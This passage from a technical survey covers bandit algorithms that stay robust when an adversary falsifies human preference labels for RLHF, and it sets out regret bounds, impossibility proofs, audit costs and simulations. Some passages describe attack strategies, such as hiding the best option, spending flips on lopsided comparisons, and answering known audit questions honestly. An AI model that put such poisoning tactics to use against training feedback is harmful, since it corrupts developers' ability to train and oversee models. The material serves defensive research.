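The second case removes the product of C and √T. He et al. also consider replacing every weight with the smallest possible one, but this would leave a factor of √T in the sum for these rounds.

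The regret is then of order β times the two sums combined, with β of order √d + αC:

(√d + αC) × (√(dT) + d/α) = d√T + αC√(dT) + d^(3/2)/α + dC.

The second term is the regret from false rewards in well-explored directions, and it grows with α. The third is the regret from discounting honest feedback, and it shrinks as α grows. Setting α = √d/C makes the second term d√T and the third dC. The total is then 2(d√T + dC), which is the Õ(d√T + dC) result. The last term, dC, does not depend on α, so no other threshold would remove it, and by the hiding argument no other algorithm could either. Since both α and β depend on C, the learner needs the budget, or a reasonable upper bound on it, as an input.

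In the running example, all four terms happen to be 20,000, so d√T + dC is 40,000. With C = 100, the sum would be 22,000. With C = 10,000, or 1% of the feedback, it would be 220,000, an average loss of 0.22 per round.

The bound is much weaker once its constants and logarithms are included. For noise, features and reward weights of scale 1 and a 1% chance of failure, the last line of the proof gives about 6.4 million, more than three times the largest possible regret. If C stays at 1,000, the run must be longer than about 4.3 million rounds before the proof guarantees anything. For the lower bound, the adversary of Bogunovic and colleagues causes a loss of over 9,000 with this budget. The theory therefore shows that the worst-case penalty is proportional to dC, but the constant of proportionality is uncertain by a factor of several hundred.

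The same rate holds even if the true reward weights change from round to round, as they might if raters' tastes shifted. Regret then compares the learner with the best single option in hindsight. Algorithms for this problem usually choose at random and scale up the rewards of rarely chosen options, which helps a strong adversary here as it does with fixed weights. Liu and colleagues obtained a bound of order √(d³T) + dC, whose corruption-free term is 89,000 in the example. Di and Gu lowered the bound to d√T + dC with an estimator whose sensitivity to any one reward does not depend on how rarely the learner chooses that option. Their method shows that this bound is achievable, but it is not yet practical for general sets of options because the number of candidates it must consider grows exponentially with d.

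### When the best option is clearly better

The clean term d√T allows for problems in which the best option is barely better than the next. He and colleagues also prove a bound for problems with a minimum gap Δ, meaning that in every round, each option is either one of the best or worse than the best by at least Δ. The regret is then of order

d²/Δ + dC.

The proof extends the previous one by observing that the loss in a round is either zero or at least Δ. Since the loss is also at most 2β·u(x_t), it must be zero whenever 2β·u(x_t) is below Δ. Only rounds with greater uncertainty can add to the regret, and the limit on the sum of squared uncertainties allows at most about d²/Δ² such rounds among those with full weight. With d = 20 and Δ = 0.1, that is 40,000 of the million rounds, and they contribute about 4,000 to the regret.

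The corruption term is still dC = 20,000, so falsification now accounts for five sixths of the total. This term is not divided by Δ, which agrees with the hiding argument, where the gap cancels. In the corresponding bound of Zhao and colleagues, the corruption term is d²C/Δ, or 4 million. Because d²/Δ grows with T only through logarithms, falsification accounts for an even larger share of the total in a longer run with the same rate of falsification.

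This version is unlikely to help much with language models. Δ is the smallest gap between the best answer and a worse one over all prompts, and a model can always produce two answers of almost equal quality. With Δ = 0.001, d²/Δ is 400,000, far worse than the ordinary bound of 20,000 for the clean part. The gap version only helps when Δ is larger than d/√T, which is 0.02 here.

### Where the noise and the features enter the proof

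The proof by He and colleagues treats honest errors and false rewards separately. False rewards may follow any pattern, and only their total size matters. Honest errors must satisfy a condition in every round. Given the options chosen so far, including the current one, and all earlier errors and falsifications, the next honest error must have an average of zero and be no more prone to extreme values than a normal distribution of scale R. The proof needs this condition to show that honest errors contribute only about R√d to the radius, even though their total size over T rounds may be much larger than C. It uses a theorem from *Online Least Squares Estimation with Self-Normalized Processes* that covers learners that choose each option based on earlier results.

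The weights do not interfere with this step because the learner fixes each one before it sees the reward, so an error that averages zero still does when multiplied by a weight between 0 and 1. A rule that gave less weight to surprising rewards would not have this property. If it cut off more high errors than low ones, for example, the remaining honest errors would no longer average to zero.

Tani and Futami (2026), in *Robust and Computationally Efficient Linear Contextual Bandits under Adversarial Corruption*, relax the limit on extreme values. They assume only that the average of |error|^p is finite for some p between 1 and 2. Their algorithm combines uncertainty weights with a loss function that limits the pull of very large errors, and its regret is of order

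d·T^(1/p) + d·T^((2−p)/(2p))·C.

With p = 2 (finite variance), the bound is again d√T + dC. With p = 1.5, which allows more extreme honest errors, both terms in the running example rise from 20,000 to 200,000, so each unit of falsification adds ten times as much to the regret, at least in this bound. Preference labels are always 0 or 1, so their errors cannot be extreme in this way. With human raters, however, honest errors may not average zero given everything that came before, as the condition requires.

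The proof uses the known features even earlier. The learner calculates u(x) from them, and u(x) determines the margin, the choice of option and the weight of each observation. To isolate the effect of the false rewards, the proof first writes every reward as x·θ* plus an honest error and a falsification, with the same true weights θ* throughout. The sum of squared uncertainties is limited to about d because all options lie in one fixed d-dimensional space, where exploring a direction permanently reduces the uncertainty about it. If training changes the features, as it usually does in a reward model, the features of the same text may later point in a direction that the learner has not explored.

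## What it costs not to know the budget

CW-OFUL needs the budget C as an input. A developer collecting preference labels doesn't know how many are false, so they have to guess C.

### Choosing a tolerance

He and colleagues replace C in the algorithm's settings with a number C̄ that the developer picks in advance. This number is the tolerance. Their guarantee has two cases:

- If C is at most C̄, the regret is of order d√T + dC̄.
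- If C exceeds C̄, the only bound is the trivial one, under which the learner may lose a fixed amount in every round.

The first bound depends on C̄, not C, so it is just as large when nobody attacks. With d = 20, T = 1,000,000 and C̄ = 10,000, the bound is 220,000 even if every label is honest, compared with 20,000 for a learner that assumes honest labels. The increase comes from the weights. With C̄ = 10,000, the weighted regression gives the first 1,000 observations in a new direction a combined weight of about half an observation, compared with about ten observations when C̄ = 1,000, so the learner needs far more feedback before it can rule anything out.

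Setting C̄ = √T makes the two terms equal. In the example, the learner then tolerates 1,000 false labels, and the bound doubles. The regret still grows as d√T, the same order as without the protection. Di and colleagues prove the same two cases for comparison feedback, where C̄ is the number of flipped labels the learner can withstand.

A run can still succeed when the corruption exceeds the tolerance. With C̄ = 1,000 and C = 1,100, the proof no longer applies, because a perfectly placed attack could push the estimate slightly outside the confidence radius, but most attacks of that size would not be perfectly placed.

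The free tolerance grows with the length of the run, but more slowly than the number of labels. The table uses d = 20 and omits constants and logarithms.

| Rounds T | Free tolerance √T | Share of all labels | Average loss at the free tolerance | Average loss when tolerating 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100 | 1% | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.04 | 0.22 |
| 100,000,000 | 10,000 | 0.01% | 0.004 | 0.20 |

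If a constant share ε of the labels is false, the number of false labels exceeds √T once T exceeds 1/ε². This happens after 10,000 rounds for ε = 1% and after a million for ε = 0.1%. Collecting more labels from the same pool of raters therefore makes the free tolerance less adequate. A tolerance that grows with the number of false labels avoids this, but the average loss then stops falling, as the last column shows.

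### Two worlds the learner cannot tell apart

A proof by He and colleagues shows that no algorithm can work out C as it goes along against a strong adversary. If an algorithm is not told C and its expected regret is at most R on every problem with honest feedback, then on some problem an adversary with a budget of order R/d can force expected regret proportional to T. When R is of order d√T, the best possible, that budget is of order √T, the same order as the corruption an algorithm can tolerate without its regret growing faster than d√T.

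The proof compares two noise-free worlds. Each has d options, and each option has its own feature. In the first world, option 1 has reward 1/4, the others have 1/8, and no feedback is falsified. Choosing any option other than option 1 adds 1/8 to the regret, so a learner with regret of at most R makes at most 8R such choices on average. These are spread over d − 1 options, so at least one, option j, is chosen at most 8R/(d − 1) times on average. A count reaches twice its average at most half the time, so with probability at least 1/2 the learner picks option j fewer than 16R/(d − 1) times.

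In the second world, option j has reward 3/8 and is the best. Whenever the learner picks it, the adversary lowers the reward to 1/8, which uses 1/4 of a unit of budget. A budget of 4R/(d − 1) therefore lasts for 16R/(d − 1) choices of option j. Until the budget runs out, the learner receives the same rewards as in the first world and makes the same choices. In at least half of all runs, it picks option j too few times to exhaust the budget, so it keeps choosing option 1 and loses 1/8 in almost every round.

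The argument needs each of its premises. A learner that knew the budget would test every option more than 16R/(d − 1) times. That would push its regret in the first world above R, which the bound d√T + dC permits because it includes the dC term even when the adversary does nothing. Without the limit R on clean regret, the learner could run those tests even without knowing the budget. And an adversary that could not see the choices would not know when to lower the reward of option j.

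Suppose R = 20,000, with d = 20 and a million rounds. An adversary with a budget of about 4,200 can then cause a regret of about 123,000 in at least half of all runs. The additive bound for a learner that knows C = 4,200 is 104,000, so at this length the theorem shows hardly any disadvantage from not knowing C. Over 100 million rounds, with R = 200,000, an adversary with a budget of about 42,000 can cause a regret of 12.5 million, while the bound for a learner that knows the budget is about 1 million.

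Bogunovic and colleagues proved the original version for two options, where a budget of 2R is enough. *A Jointly Efficient and Near-Optimal Algorithm for Heteroskedastic Generalized Linear Bandits* (Kim, Lee and Yun, 2026) extends the argument of He and colleagues to rewards with normally distributed noise. The adversary subtracts the same amount each time the learner picks option j, so the noisy rewards have the same distribution in both worlds.

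### Paying for more tolerance

The theorem allows an algorithm to tolerate more falsification if its clean regret is higher. With C̄ = R/d, CW-OFUL has clean regret of order R and a tolerance of R/d, the most the theorem allows for any R between d√T and T. For example, setting C̄ = T^(3/4) tolerates 31,600 false labels over a million rounds, or 3.2%, and the corresponding part of the average loss is 0.63 with d = 20. Over 100 million rounds, that part falls to 0.2 and the tolerated share to 1%.

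Some algorithms replace the fixed tolerance with a penalty that rises steadily with C. The method of Bogunovic and colleagues for an unknown budget starts with wide margins of error and narrows them in each phase. If it discards the best option in a late phase, the options it keeps are still good enough to limit the loss. Its penalty contains a term of order C², which reaches T when C reaches √T, so the method fails at the same level of corruption as the fixed tolerance. Wang and colleagues prove that any bound of the form T^a + C^b must have b at least 1/a. Achieving regret of order √T without corruption (a = 1/2) therefore requires a penalty of at least C². With a = 3/4, the penalty can fall to C^(4/3), which reaches T at C = T^(3/4).

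Not knowing the budget can increase regret much less in other problems. *Decoupling Corruption and Horizon in Robust Contextual Pricing* (2026) considers a seller who sets a price in each round. No algorithm can guarantee regret of order C + log T with probability 1 − 1/T without knowing C, even with a single feature. The obstacle is again that the informative choices incur high regret. In the proof, only prices above 1/2 distinguish the two worlds, and each of them loses 1/2 if the feedback is honest. But the proof applies only to algorithms whose clean regret is below the order of log² T, so it establishes an increase of about one extra factor of log T, compared with the jump to linear regret in the linear bandit.

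A learner can also avoid the trade-off if it explores every direction without having to choose to. The greedy learner of Bogunovic and colleagues, which relies on randomly varying features, does not need to know C. The two worlds above, by contrast, have a fixed list of options, one of which the learner rarely tries. Prompts to a language model vary a great deal, but their features seldom vary in the direction of a rare kind of prompt.

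### Running several guesses at once

Against a weak adversary, a learner that doesn't know the corruption budget C can do nearly as well as one that does. Wei and colleagues' method, COBE, achieves this by running several copies of a robust algorithm, each with a different guess of C.

Suppose the copies are versions of CW-OFUL with guesses of 1,000, 2,000, 4,000, 8,000 and so on. In every round, COBE draws one copy at random to choose the option. It draws the first copy slightly more than half the time, the second a quarter of the time, the third an eighth and the fourth a sixteenth. Because a weak adversary commits before the draw, a copy that acts in a sixteenth of the rounds faces only about a sixteenth of the falsification. The copy with a guess of 8,000 in total therefore needs a tolerance of only about 500, plus an allowance for chance. The same calculation gives about 500 for all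 the other copies, so the cautious guesses add little more regret than the optimistic ones.

If the true budget is 8,000, the first copy encounters about 4,000 units of falsification and may fail, while the fourth remains reliable. COBE detects this by comparing how much reward the copies collect, after adjusting for how often each one acts. If a copy with a smaller guess falls behind one with a larger guess by more than their regret bounds allow, COBE discards the smallest guess and restarts with the others. He and colleagues calculate that COBE with CW-OFUL has regret of order d√T + dC′, where C′ is the budget for weak adversaries, which is the same order as when the learner is given C′.

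This does not contradict the impossibility theorem, because a weak adversary would have to lower the reward of option j in every round, a total reduction of 250,000 over a million rounds. With a budget that large, dC′ exceeds T, so the bound gives no useful guarantee.

A strong adversary acts after COBE has drawn a copy. If it can tell from the chosen option which copy is acting, it can use all 8,000 units against the fourth copy, which allows for only 500. Di and Gu describe the same tactic against algorithms that choose options at random. Kim and colleagues note that COBE's guarantee holds only if the adversary chooses its changes before the draw.

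Di and colleagues report the same division between weak and strong adversaries for comparison feedback. COBE works only against weak adversaries in this setting, so for strong ones they rely on the tolerance C̄. They also describe a 2021 algorithm by Agarwal and colleagues that doesn't require knowing C, but it is designed for an adversary that decides which comparisons to falsify before the learner selects a pair. In RLHF the adversary is strong, so the relevant guarantee is the one based on C̄.

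### What could justify a tolerance

The two-world argument also shows that a learner cannot tell from the labels alone how many of them are false. In the second world, the learner sees the same data as in a run with C = 0. Any estimate of C computed from those data would therefore be the same in both worlds, so evidence about C has to come from outside the run.

Recent work on preference data usually assumes that someone already has this evidence. Ni and Lai (2026), in *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, give the learner an upper bound on the number of flips. The learner receives one label for each attempt at a task and cannot repeat the query to check it. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) studies a fixed dataset and a method that trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. Its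 defender also knows an upper bound on the flips but has no clean labels to check it against. Kim and colleagues point out that an overestimate is safe but can increase the regret bound. This makes the assumption easier to satisfy but doesn't settle how large the overestimate should be.

A developer could check for falsified labels by having trusted raters label a random sample of the comparisons again, but honest raters often disagree. If the answers in a typical pair differ by 1 in reward, two honest raters disagree on 39% of pairs under the Bradley–Terry model. Flipping 0.1% of the original labels at random would raise this rate by only 0.02 percentage points. To distinguish that rise from chance at two standard errors, the developer would need about 21 million repeated labels, 21 times the size of the dataset. Detecting flips in 1% of the labels would take about 209,000 repeated labels,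 and detecting flips in 10% would take about 2,100. These figures assume that the developer already knows the exact rate at which honest raters disagree. The developer can therefore use an audit to catch a vendor that falsifies a tenth of its labels, but not to confirm that fewer than 1,000 labels in a million are false.

Pairs with an obvious answer are much more informative. At a reward difference of 5, honest raters choose the worse answer only 0.7% of the time, and about 27,000 such pairs would be enough to detect a 0.1% rate of random flips. But an adversary who recognises the test questions can answer them honestly and save their flips for close comparisons or rare prompts.

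Ordinary carelessness also complicates the choice. If the fitted model includes a constant rate of random answers, as Christiano and colleagues' model did, those answers need not count against the tolerance. If it doesn't, and raters answer at random 10% of the time, then at a reward difference of 1 the random answers shift the preference probabilities as much as about 23,000 flips in a million labels would. That is 23 times the free tolerance. A bias that raters share would also count against the tolerance.

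The most usable evidence may be a limit on how many labels each person can supply. If no annotator supplies more than 1,000 labels, a tolerance of 1,000 covers one dishonest annotator, whatever that person does. With a limit of 100 labels each, it covers ten. The developer does not need to judge which labels are false, but must be confident that the accounts belong to different people and that no more of them act together than the tolerance covers. This gives little protection against a vendor that supplies 10% of the labels, because covering that vendor would require a tolerance of 100,000, at which the bound guarantees very little. The developer would first have to limit the vendor's share.

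## From numerical rewards to comparisons

The hiding attack on linear bandits also works when the feedback consists of comparisons, and each unit of budget lasts for more rounds. Suppose one option is better than the rest by Δ, and raters prefer it to any of them with probability 1/2 + κΔ, where κ is the slope of the link function, the curve that turns a difference in reward into a probability of being preferred. To make this option look no better than the others, the adversary has to lower its win rate to one half. This takes only κΔ flips per comparison on average, since the other labels can stay as they are.

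With the Bradley–Terry model, the slope at small differences is 1/4. If Δ = 0.2, the better option wins 55 comparisons out of 100, and the adversary reverses 5 of those wins. A budget of 1,000 flips then lasts 20,000 comparisons. With numerical rewards, the adversary had to subtract 0.2 at every trial, so the same budget lasted only 5,000 trials.

The learner needs this many comparisons of each option before it can rule that option out. Each comparison tests two options, so d = 20 options require 10 × 20,000 = 200,000 rounds. When both options shown are ordinary, the learner loses 0.2 on each, or 0.4 per round, so the total loss is about 80,000. In general, C flips hide the better option for C/(κΔ) comparisons, testing all d options takes d/2 times as many rounds, and the learner loses 2Δ per round. The total loss is therefore dC/κ, and the gap Δ cancels as it did with numerical rewards.

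The penalty for falsified comparisons is therefore still proportional to dC, but 1/κ times as large. Di and colleagues prove an upper bound of the same form, Õ((d√T + dC)/κ), for an algorithm called RCDB (robust contextual dueling bandits). The usefulness of that bound depends mostly on κ.

### Fitting a reward to weighted comparisons

RCDB adapts CW-OFUL, the linear bandit algorithm with uncertainty weighting, to pairs of answers. For each comparison, it subtracts the features of the second answer from those of the first. If the answers have features (0.8, 0.3) and (0.5, 0.1), the difference is z = (0.3, 0.2). The label o is 1 if the rater preferred the first answer and 0 otherwise. The estimated reward weights θ are the solution of

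λθ + Σ w_i (σ(θ·z_i) − o_i) z_i = 0,

where σ is the link function and w_i is the weight of comparison i. If every w_i is 1, this is the usual fit of a Bradley–Terry model, and λ plays the same role as in ridge regression.

A flip changes o_i by exactly 1, so it shifts the sum by w_i z_i, no matter how one-sided the comparison was. The proof can therefore bound the adversary's total influence on this equation in the same way as in linear regression. The link function matters in the next step, which converts a shift in the equation into an error in θ. Where the link function is flat, the predicted probability barely changes with θ, so offsetting even a small shift requires a large change in θ.

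RCDB allows for this by treating every comparison as if it lay on the flattest part of the curve, where the slope is κ. Its design matrix is

V = λI + κ Σ w_i z_i z_iᵀ.

With κ = 0.1, a comparison counts a tenth as much as a numerical reward. RCDB then calculates the uncertainty u(z) and the weight w from this matrix the same way CW-OFUL does.

The uncertainty is about the difference between two answers rather than each answer separately. Suppose RCDB's data so far include few answers in verse. A comparison between a poem and a prose answer then gets a low weight. If two poems differ only in length, the verse feature cancels out of z, and the label is informative only about length. If RCDB already has a precise estimate of the effect of length, the comparison can get full weight.

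### Choosing which two answers to show

In each round, RCDB picks the pair of answers a and b with the highest value of

θ·(x_a + x_b) + β·u(x_a − x_b),

where x_a and x_b are their features and β is the confidence radius. The first part favours answers with high estimated rewards. The second is a bonus for pairs whose difference is uncertain.

Suppose the estimated rewards are 0.65 for answer a and 0.55 for answer b. If RCDB shows a twice, the value is 1.30, with no bonus because an answer doesn't differ from itself. If it shows a with b, the value is 1.20 plus the bonus. RCDB therefore compares the two answers while the bonus exceeds 0.10, and after that it shows a twice. Since z is then zero, the labels for this prompt contain no information, and the adversary gains nothing by flipping them. In RLHF, this would mean the developer stops collecting comparisons for the prompt.

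The rule also limits the loss in each round. RCDB could have paired the best answer with a or with b, but neither pair had a higher value than the one it chose. Di and colleagues add these two inequalities and allow a margin of β·u for the error in each estimated difference. The combined loss of a and b is then at most 2β·u(x_a − x_b), even though RCDB learns only about the difference between the two answers.

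### Where the two factors of κ come from

The confidence radius has to be of order √(d/κ) to cover honest errors. False labels add at most αC to it, as in CW-OFUL. Setting the threshold α = √d/(C√κ) makes αC equal to √(d/κ), so the radius stays of order √(d/κ) even under attack.

The proof then adds up the uncertainties in two groups of rounds, as for linear bandits (logarithms omitted):

- In rounds with full weight, they add up to at most √(dT/κ).
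- In rounds with reduced weight, they add up to at most d/(ακ).

Multiplying by the radius gives

√(d/κ) × (√(dT/κ) + d/(ακ)) = d√T/κ + dC/κ.

The clean term gets one factor of 1/√κ from the radius and another from the sum. In the corruption term, the √κ in the threshold cancels the one in the radius, and the remaining 1/κ comes from the sum over rounds with reduced weight.

The formula leaves out large constants. If features and reward weights have length at most 1 and the bound is allowed a 1% chance of failing, the last line of the proof gives a bound of about 76 million for d = 20, T = 1,000,000 and C = 1,000, even though no learner can lose more than 4 million in that case.

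### How small κ is for the logistic curve

On the logistic curve, the slope at a point where one answer wins with probability p is p(1 − p). The most one-sided comparison that can occur therefore determines κ. Di and colleagues assume that features have length at most 1 and reward weights have length at most B. Rewards then lie between −B and B, two answers can differ by up to 2B, and

1/κ = 2 + e^(2B) + e^(−2B).

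The table applies this to the running example. Each of the two answers in a round adds at most 2B to the regret, so the regret over T rounds is at most 4BT.

| B | Best possible answer beats worst | 1/κ | (d√T + dC)/κ | Largest possible regret, 4BT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% of the time | 9.5 | 381,000 | 4 million |
| 3 | 99.75% | 405 | 16 million | 12 million |
| 5 | 99.995% | 22,000 | 881 million | 20 million |

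Even without constants and logarithms, the bound is informative only in the first row, where B = 1. That value is hard to reconcile with real preferences, because raters would have to choose the worst possible answer over the best in 12% of comparisons between the two. If they did so in 1% of those comparisons, 1/κ would be 101 and the bound would be about 4 million, a little under half of the largest possible regret.

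The number of rounds needed for the bound to fall below the largest possible regret rises steeply with B. If the adversary flips √T labels, that number is about 1.8 million for B = 3 and about 1.9 billion for B = 5.

The exponential growth comes from easy comparisons. Adding a few terrible answers to the set of options increases B and reduces κ, even if the learner never shows them. In practice, a learner quickly stops showing such answers, so a bound that treats every comparison as if it involved one is probably far too pessimistic.

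### What the lower bound assumes about rewards

Di and colleagues also prove that every algorithm has regret of order (d√T + dC)/κ on some problem, and conclude that RCDB is optimal in κ as well as in d, T and C. The proof starts with a linear link function with slope 1, cut off at probabilities of 0 and 1. For the corruption term, it uses d problems. In problem i, option i has reward 1/4 and all others have reward 0, so option i wins 75% of its comparisons and the others are evenly matched with each other.

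Whenever option i comes up, the adversary replaces the label with a coin toss, and it stops after C such comparisons. As in the proof by Bogunovic and colleagues, the learner cannot try every option often enough to exhaust the budget. After dC/4 rounds, it may still know nothing about which option is good, and it has lost about dC/8, or 2,500 in the running example. (This adversary is wasteful. It only needs to flip a quarter of the labels to make the option look even, so the same budget could last four times as long.)

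The proof so far assumes that κ is 1. For smaller κ, it replaces the link function σ(x) with σ(κx) and divides the features of every option by κ. The two changes cancel in every preference probability, so the learner receives the same labels and makes the same choices. But all rewards, and therefore the regret, are 1/κ times as large.

This step breaks the paper's own assumption that features have length at most 1. Shortening the features again requires B to grow to 1/(4κ). The claim that RCDB is optimal in κ therefore depends on rewards whose range grows in proportion to 1/κ. For the logistic curve, the range grows only as the logarithm of 1/κ. With 1/κ = 405, for instance, the lower bound uses rewards up to about 101, while the logistic curve reaches the same κ with rewards up to 3. Rescaling doesn't change regret as a share of the largest possible regret, so the proof doesn't show that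 a smaller κ makes the problem harder by that measure.

If the link function has slope κ at equal rewards, the hiding argument gives the factor 1/κ without any rescaling. Suppose κ = 0.01 and the better option's reward is higher by 1, so that raters prefer it 51% of the time. The adversary needs only one flip per 100 comparisons to hide this preference, so 1,000 flips hide the option for 100,000 comparisons. Testing 20 options then takes a million rounds and adds two million to the regret, which equals dC/κ with d = 20 and C = 1,000. The factor 1/κ therefore reflects real regret when raters can barely tell good answers from bad ones.

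The logistic curve is different because it is steep at equal rewards and flat only at large differences. If the better option is ahead by B, making it look ordinary takes σ(B) − 1/2 flips per comparison, which is at least 0.23 when B is 1 or more. Testing all 20 options then adds regret of about 87,000 for B = 1, 133,000 for B = 3 and 203,000 for B = 5. For the same values of B, dC/κ is 190,000, 8.1 million and 441 million. The regret from the attack grows roughly in proportion to B, while the upper bound grows exponentially. The true penalty lies between the two, but neither argument shows where.

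### RCDB-S: using the slope of each comparison

Di and colleagues designed RCDB-S, a version of the algorithm for the logistic curve, to use the slope at each comparison instead of the smallest slope anywhere. The true slope depends on the unknown reward difference, so the algorithm calculates the largest plausible difference for the pair, which is the estimated difference plus a margin of error. It then uses the slope at that point, or κ if κ is larger. If even the largest plausible difference is close to zero, the slope used is nearly 1/4.

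The change pays off because a good learner mostly shows pairs that are close. If both answers are nearly as good as the best one, they must also be nearly as good as each other, so the differences within pairs add up to no more than the regret. Low regret therefore means few comparisons on the flat part of the curve. The proof uses this to bound regret by

Õ(dB^1.5·√T + dBC/κ + d²B²(1/κ² + B/κ)).

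The √T term no longer contains 1/κ and now grows polynomially with B. The last term covers the early rounds, when the learner still shows answers of very different quality. Apart from logarithmic factors, it doesn't grow with T.

The corruption term keeps its 1/κ because a strong adversary can choose which comparisons to falsify. Take 1,000 comparisons between two answers that differ by 6 in reward. Honest raters choose the worse answer only about 2.5 times. If the adversary flips five more labels in favor of the worse answer, a model fitted to these comparisons alone estimates the difference at 4.9 instead of 6. Five flips among 1,000 comparisons of equally good answers would shift the estimate by only 0.02, so the same number of flips shifts it about 55 times as far on the flat part of the curve. An honest learner seldom shows such unequal pairs, and mostly early in the run, but the adversary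 can save its budget for them.

In the running example with B = 1, the RCDB-S bound is about 251,000, compared with 381,000 for RCDB. With B = 3, it is about 620 million, compared with 16 million, because the last term alone is 596 million. Even with honest labels, the RCDB-S bound becomes the smaller of the two only after about 5.5 billion rounds, and in runs that long the penalty for each false label is still B/κ times d.

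### RCDB under four attacks

Di and colleagues tested RCDB in simulations with d = 5 features, 32 options and logistic preferences. The true reward weights had length 2, each run lasted 2,000 rounds, and the adversary could flip 45 labels, which is √T rounded up. They tried four attacks:

- The greedy attack flips the first 45 labels.
- The random attack flips labels with a fixed probability until the budget runs out.
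- The "adversarial" attack flips only labels that favour the truly better option, so that at the start of the run the learner sees nothing but wrong labels.
- The misleading attack picks one inferior option and makes it win every comparison it takes part in.

Under every attack, RCDB had lower average regret over ten runs than three existing algorithms, MaxInP, CoLSTIM and MaxPairUCB. MaxPairUCB is the most informative competitor because it chooses pairs by the same rule as RCDB but gives every comparison full weight. The researchers tuned the three competitors separately for each attack but set RCDB's parameters from C alone. CoLSTIM was the strongest competitor against the greedy and random attacks, but the misleading attack harmed its performance most.

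A further test varied the number of greedy flips from 20 to 200, or from 1% to 10% of all labels. Regret rose roughly in proportion to the number of flips, and RCDB's was much lower than the other algorithms'.

These results go beyond what the theorem guarantees. With B = 2, 1/κ is about 57, and the bound for 45 flips is about 25,000 even without constants. The largest possible regret is only 16,000, so the theorem allows any outcome in the setting where the linear increase appeared. However, the simulations met all of RCDB's assumptions. RCDB was given C and all the features, and the honest labels followed the logistic curve exactly. The test that varied C also used an attack that ignores which options the learner shows, so it provides little evidence about the worst case.

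### Labels that arrive late

RCDB assumes that each label arrives before the next choice, but vendors return labels in batches. Oh (2026), in *Robust Linear Dueling Bandits with Post-serving Context under Unknown Delays*, extends the method to late labels. The extended algorithm, RCDP-UCB, also handles features that become known only after the choice, such as the temperature of a delivered meal. Apart from the cost of learning to predict those features, its regret is of order

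d(√T + C + D),

where D measures the delay. If delays vary randomly and independently around a mean, D is that mean. If an adversary sets them, D is the square root of the total delay Λ, added up over all rounds. Oh states this bound without κ, so it describes how regret grows for a fixed link function.

A simpler analysis would multiply C by D, because each false label has more influence when other labels are still missing. RCDP-UCB avoids this by calculating weights from all the pairs it has shown, including those whose labels have not arrived. A pair's features are known as soon as the pair is chosen, so neither a delay nor a flip can affect the weight. The threshold becomes α = √d/(C + D), so the developer needs to estimate the delays as well as the number of false labels.

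Suppose the million comparisons arrive in 50 batches of 20,000. The average label then arrives about 10,000 rounds late, and the total delay is 10 billion. These waiting times follow a fixed pattern instead of varying independently, so the adversarial version applies, with D = 100,000. The delay term dD is 2 million, 100 times the false-label term of 20,000.

That figure is probably too high for regular batches. Oh proves that some pattern of delays causes regret of at least order √(dΛ), which is 447,000 here, but the worst patterns leave the learner without feedback for much longer. If no label arrived during the first 141,000 rounds and every later label arrived immediately, the total delay would also be 10 billion. With weekly batches, the learner waits at most 20,000 rounds before it can adjust.

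In Oh's simulations without late-arriving features, the adversary could flip 25 labels, and the delays either averaged 100 rounds or totalled 10,000. RCDP-UCB had lower regret than RCDB under both kinds of delay. This supports using a single weight to account for both delays and flips, although the simulations had fewer flips and shorter delays than a labelling vendor would produce.

### Finite lists of options without a reward function

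Earlier work on falsified comparisons allowed only a fixed list of K options but assumed less about preferences, which did not have to come from a reward. Raters could prefer B to C, C to D and D to B, as long as one option, called the Condorcet winner, beat each of the others more than half the time. The gap Δ_i is the amount by which the Condorcet winner's chance of beating option i exceeds 1/2, and regret adds up these gaps. Since the gaps and regret are both measured in probabilities, κ does not appear.

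*Stochastic Dueling Bandits with Adversarial Corruption* (Agarwal, Agarwal and Patil, 2021) shows that existing algorithms for this problem can fail for the rest of the run after on the order of log T/Δ_min flips, where Δ_min is the smallest gap. With T = 1,000,000 and a gap of 0.1, this is about 140 flips. The paper's own algorithm compares its current favourite with other options drawn at random, drawing those that seem close to the best more often. An option that wins most of its comparisons with the favourite replaces it. The algorithm builds on the one in *Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* and, like it, never drops an option permanently and estimates the gaps only from recent data.

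The corruption term in its regret bound is K²C/Δ_min. Agarwal and colleagues also prove that regret must grow linearly with C. Only flips in comparisons that involve the Condorcet winner count towards C, because without a common reward, comparing two other options provides no information about the winner. In RCDB's setting, all options share the same reward weights, so a false label on any pair can distort the estimated reward of every other option.

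In *Versatile Dueling Bandits*, Saha and Gaillard (2022) obtained a much smaller penalty with a simpler method. Two copies of an ordinary bandit algorithm play against each other. In each round, each copy picks one option and records a loss if the rater prefers the other copy's option. An option's chance of losing changes as the opponent changes its choices, so the algorithm must work even when losses follow no fixed distribution. The corruption term in the expected regret is only 2C, regardless of the number of options.

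For K = 20, gaps of 0.1, a million rounds and C = 1,000, this bound is about 14,900, including all constants and logarithms. The largest possible regret is 100,000, because Saha and Gaillard average the losses of the two options instead of adding them. In the same example, the corruption term of Agarwal and colleagues is 4 million, while the largest possible regret under their definition is 200,000.

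A penalty of 2C is compatible with the hiding argument, in which the penalty is proportional to the number of options, because both papers assume a weak adversary that acts before seeing which pair the learner compares. C counts every reversed result of the Condorcet winner, even if the learner never sees that comparison. To make the Condorcet winner look ordinary, this adversary has to lower its win rate against all 19 other options by 0.1, which takes an average of 1.9 flips per round, so a budget of 1,000 lasts about 526 rounds. An adversary that sees the pair first would use an average of 0.1 flips each time the winner appears, and the same budget would last for 10,000 of those comparisons.

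*Attack and Defense on Dueling Bandits* (2025) makes the same criticism of earlier attacks, which often change the outcomes of comparisons the learner never chose. It proposes an adversary that sees and falsifies only the comparison the learner has chosen. A rater in RLHF is in this position, so the 2C penalty doesn't carry over to RLHF.

Saha and Gaillard also ran simulations with ten options in which they flipped 20% or 40% of the labels at random. Regret rose for every algorithm, but theirs still had the lowest. Random flips at a constant rate are a mild test. Flipping 40% of the labels shrinks every gap to a fifth of its size but doesn't change which option is best, so the learner can still find it with enough comparisons. An adversary who chooses which labels to flip can reverse the order of the options with far fewer flips.

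### Errors that fade over time

Most raters are not adversaries, and their errors may shrink with practice. Cheng and colleagues ask whether such errors harm learning less than arbitrary falsification does. In their model, a rater misperceives the difference in reward between two options, and the error in round t is at most of order t^(ρ−1), for some ρ between 0 and 1. Over T rounds, these errors add up to at most order T^ρ.

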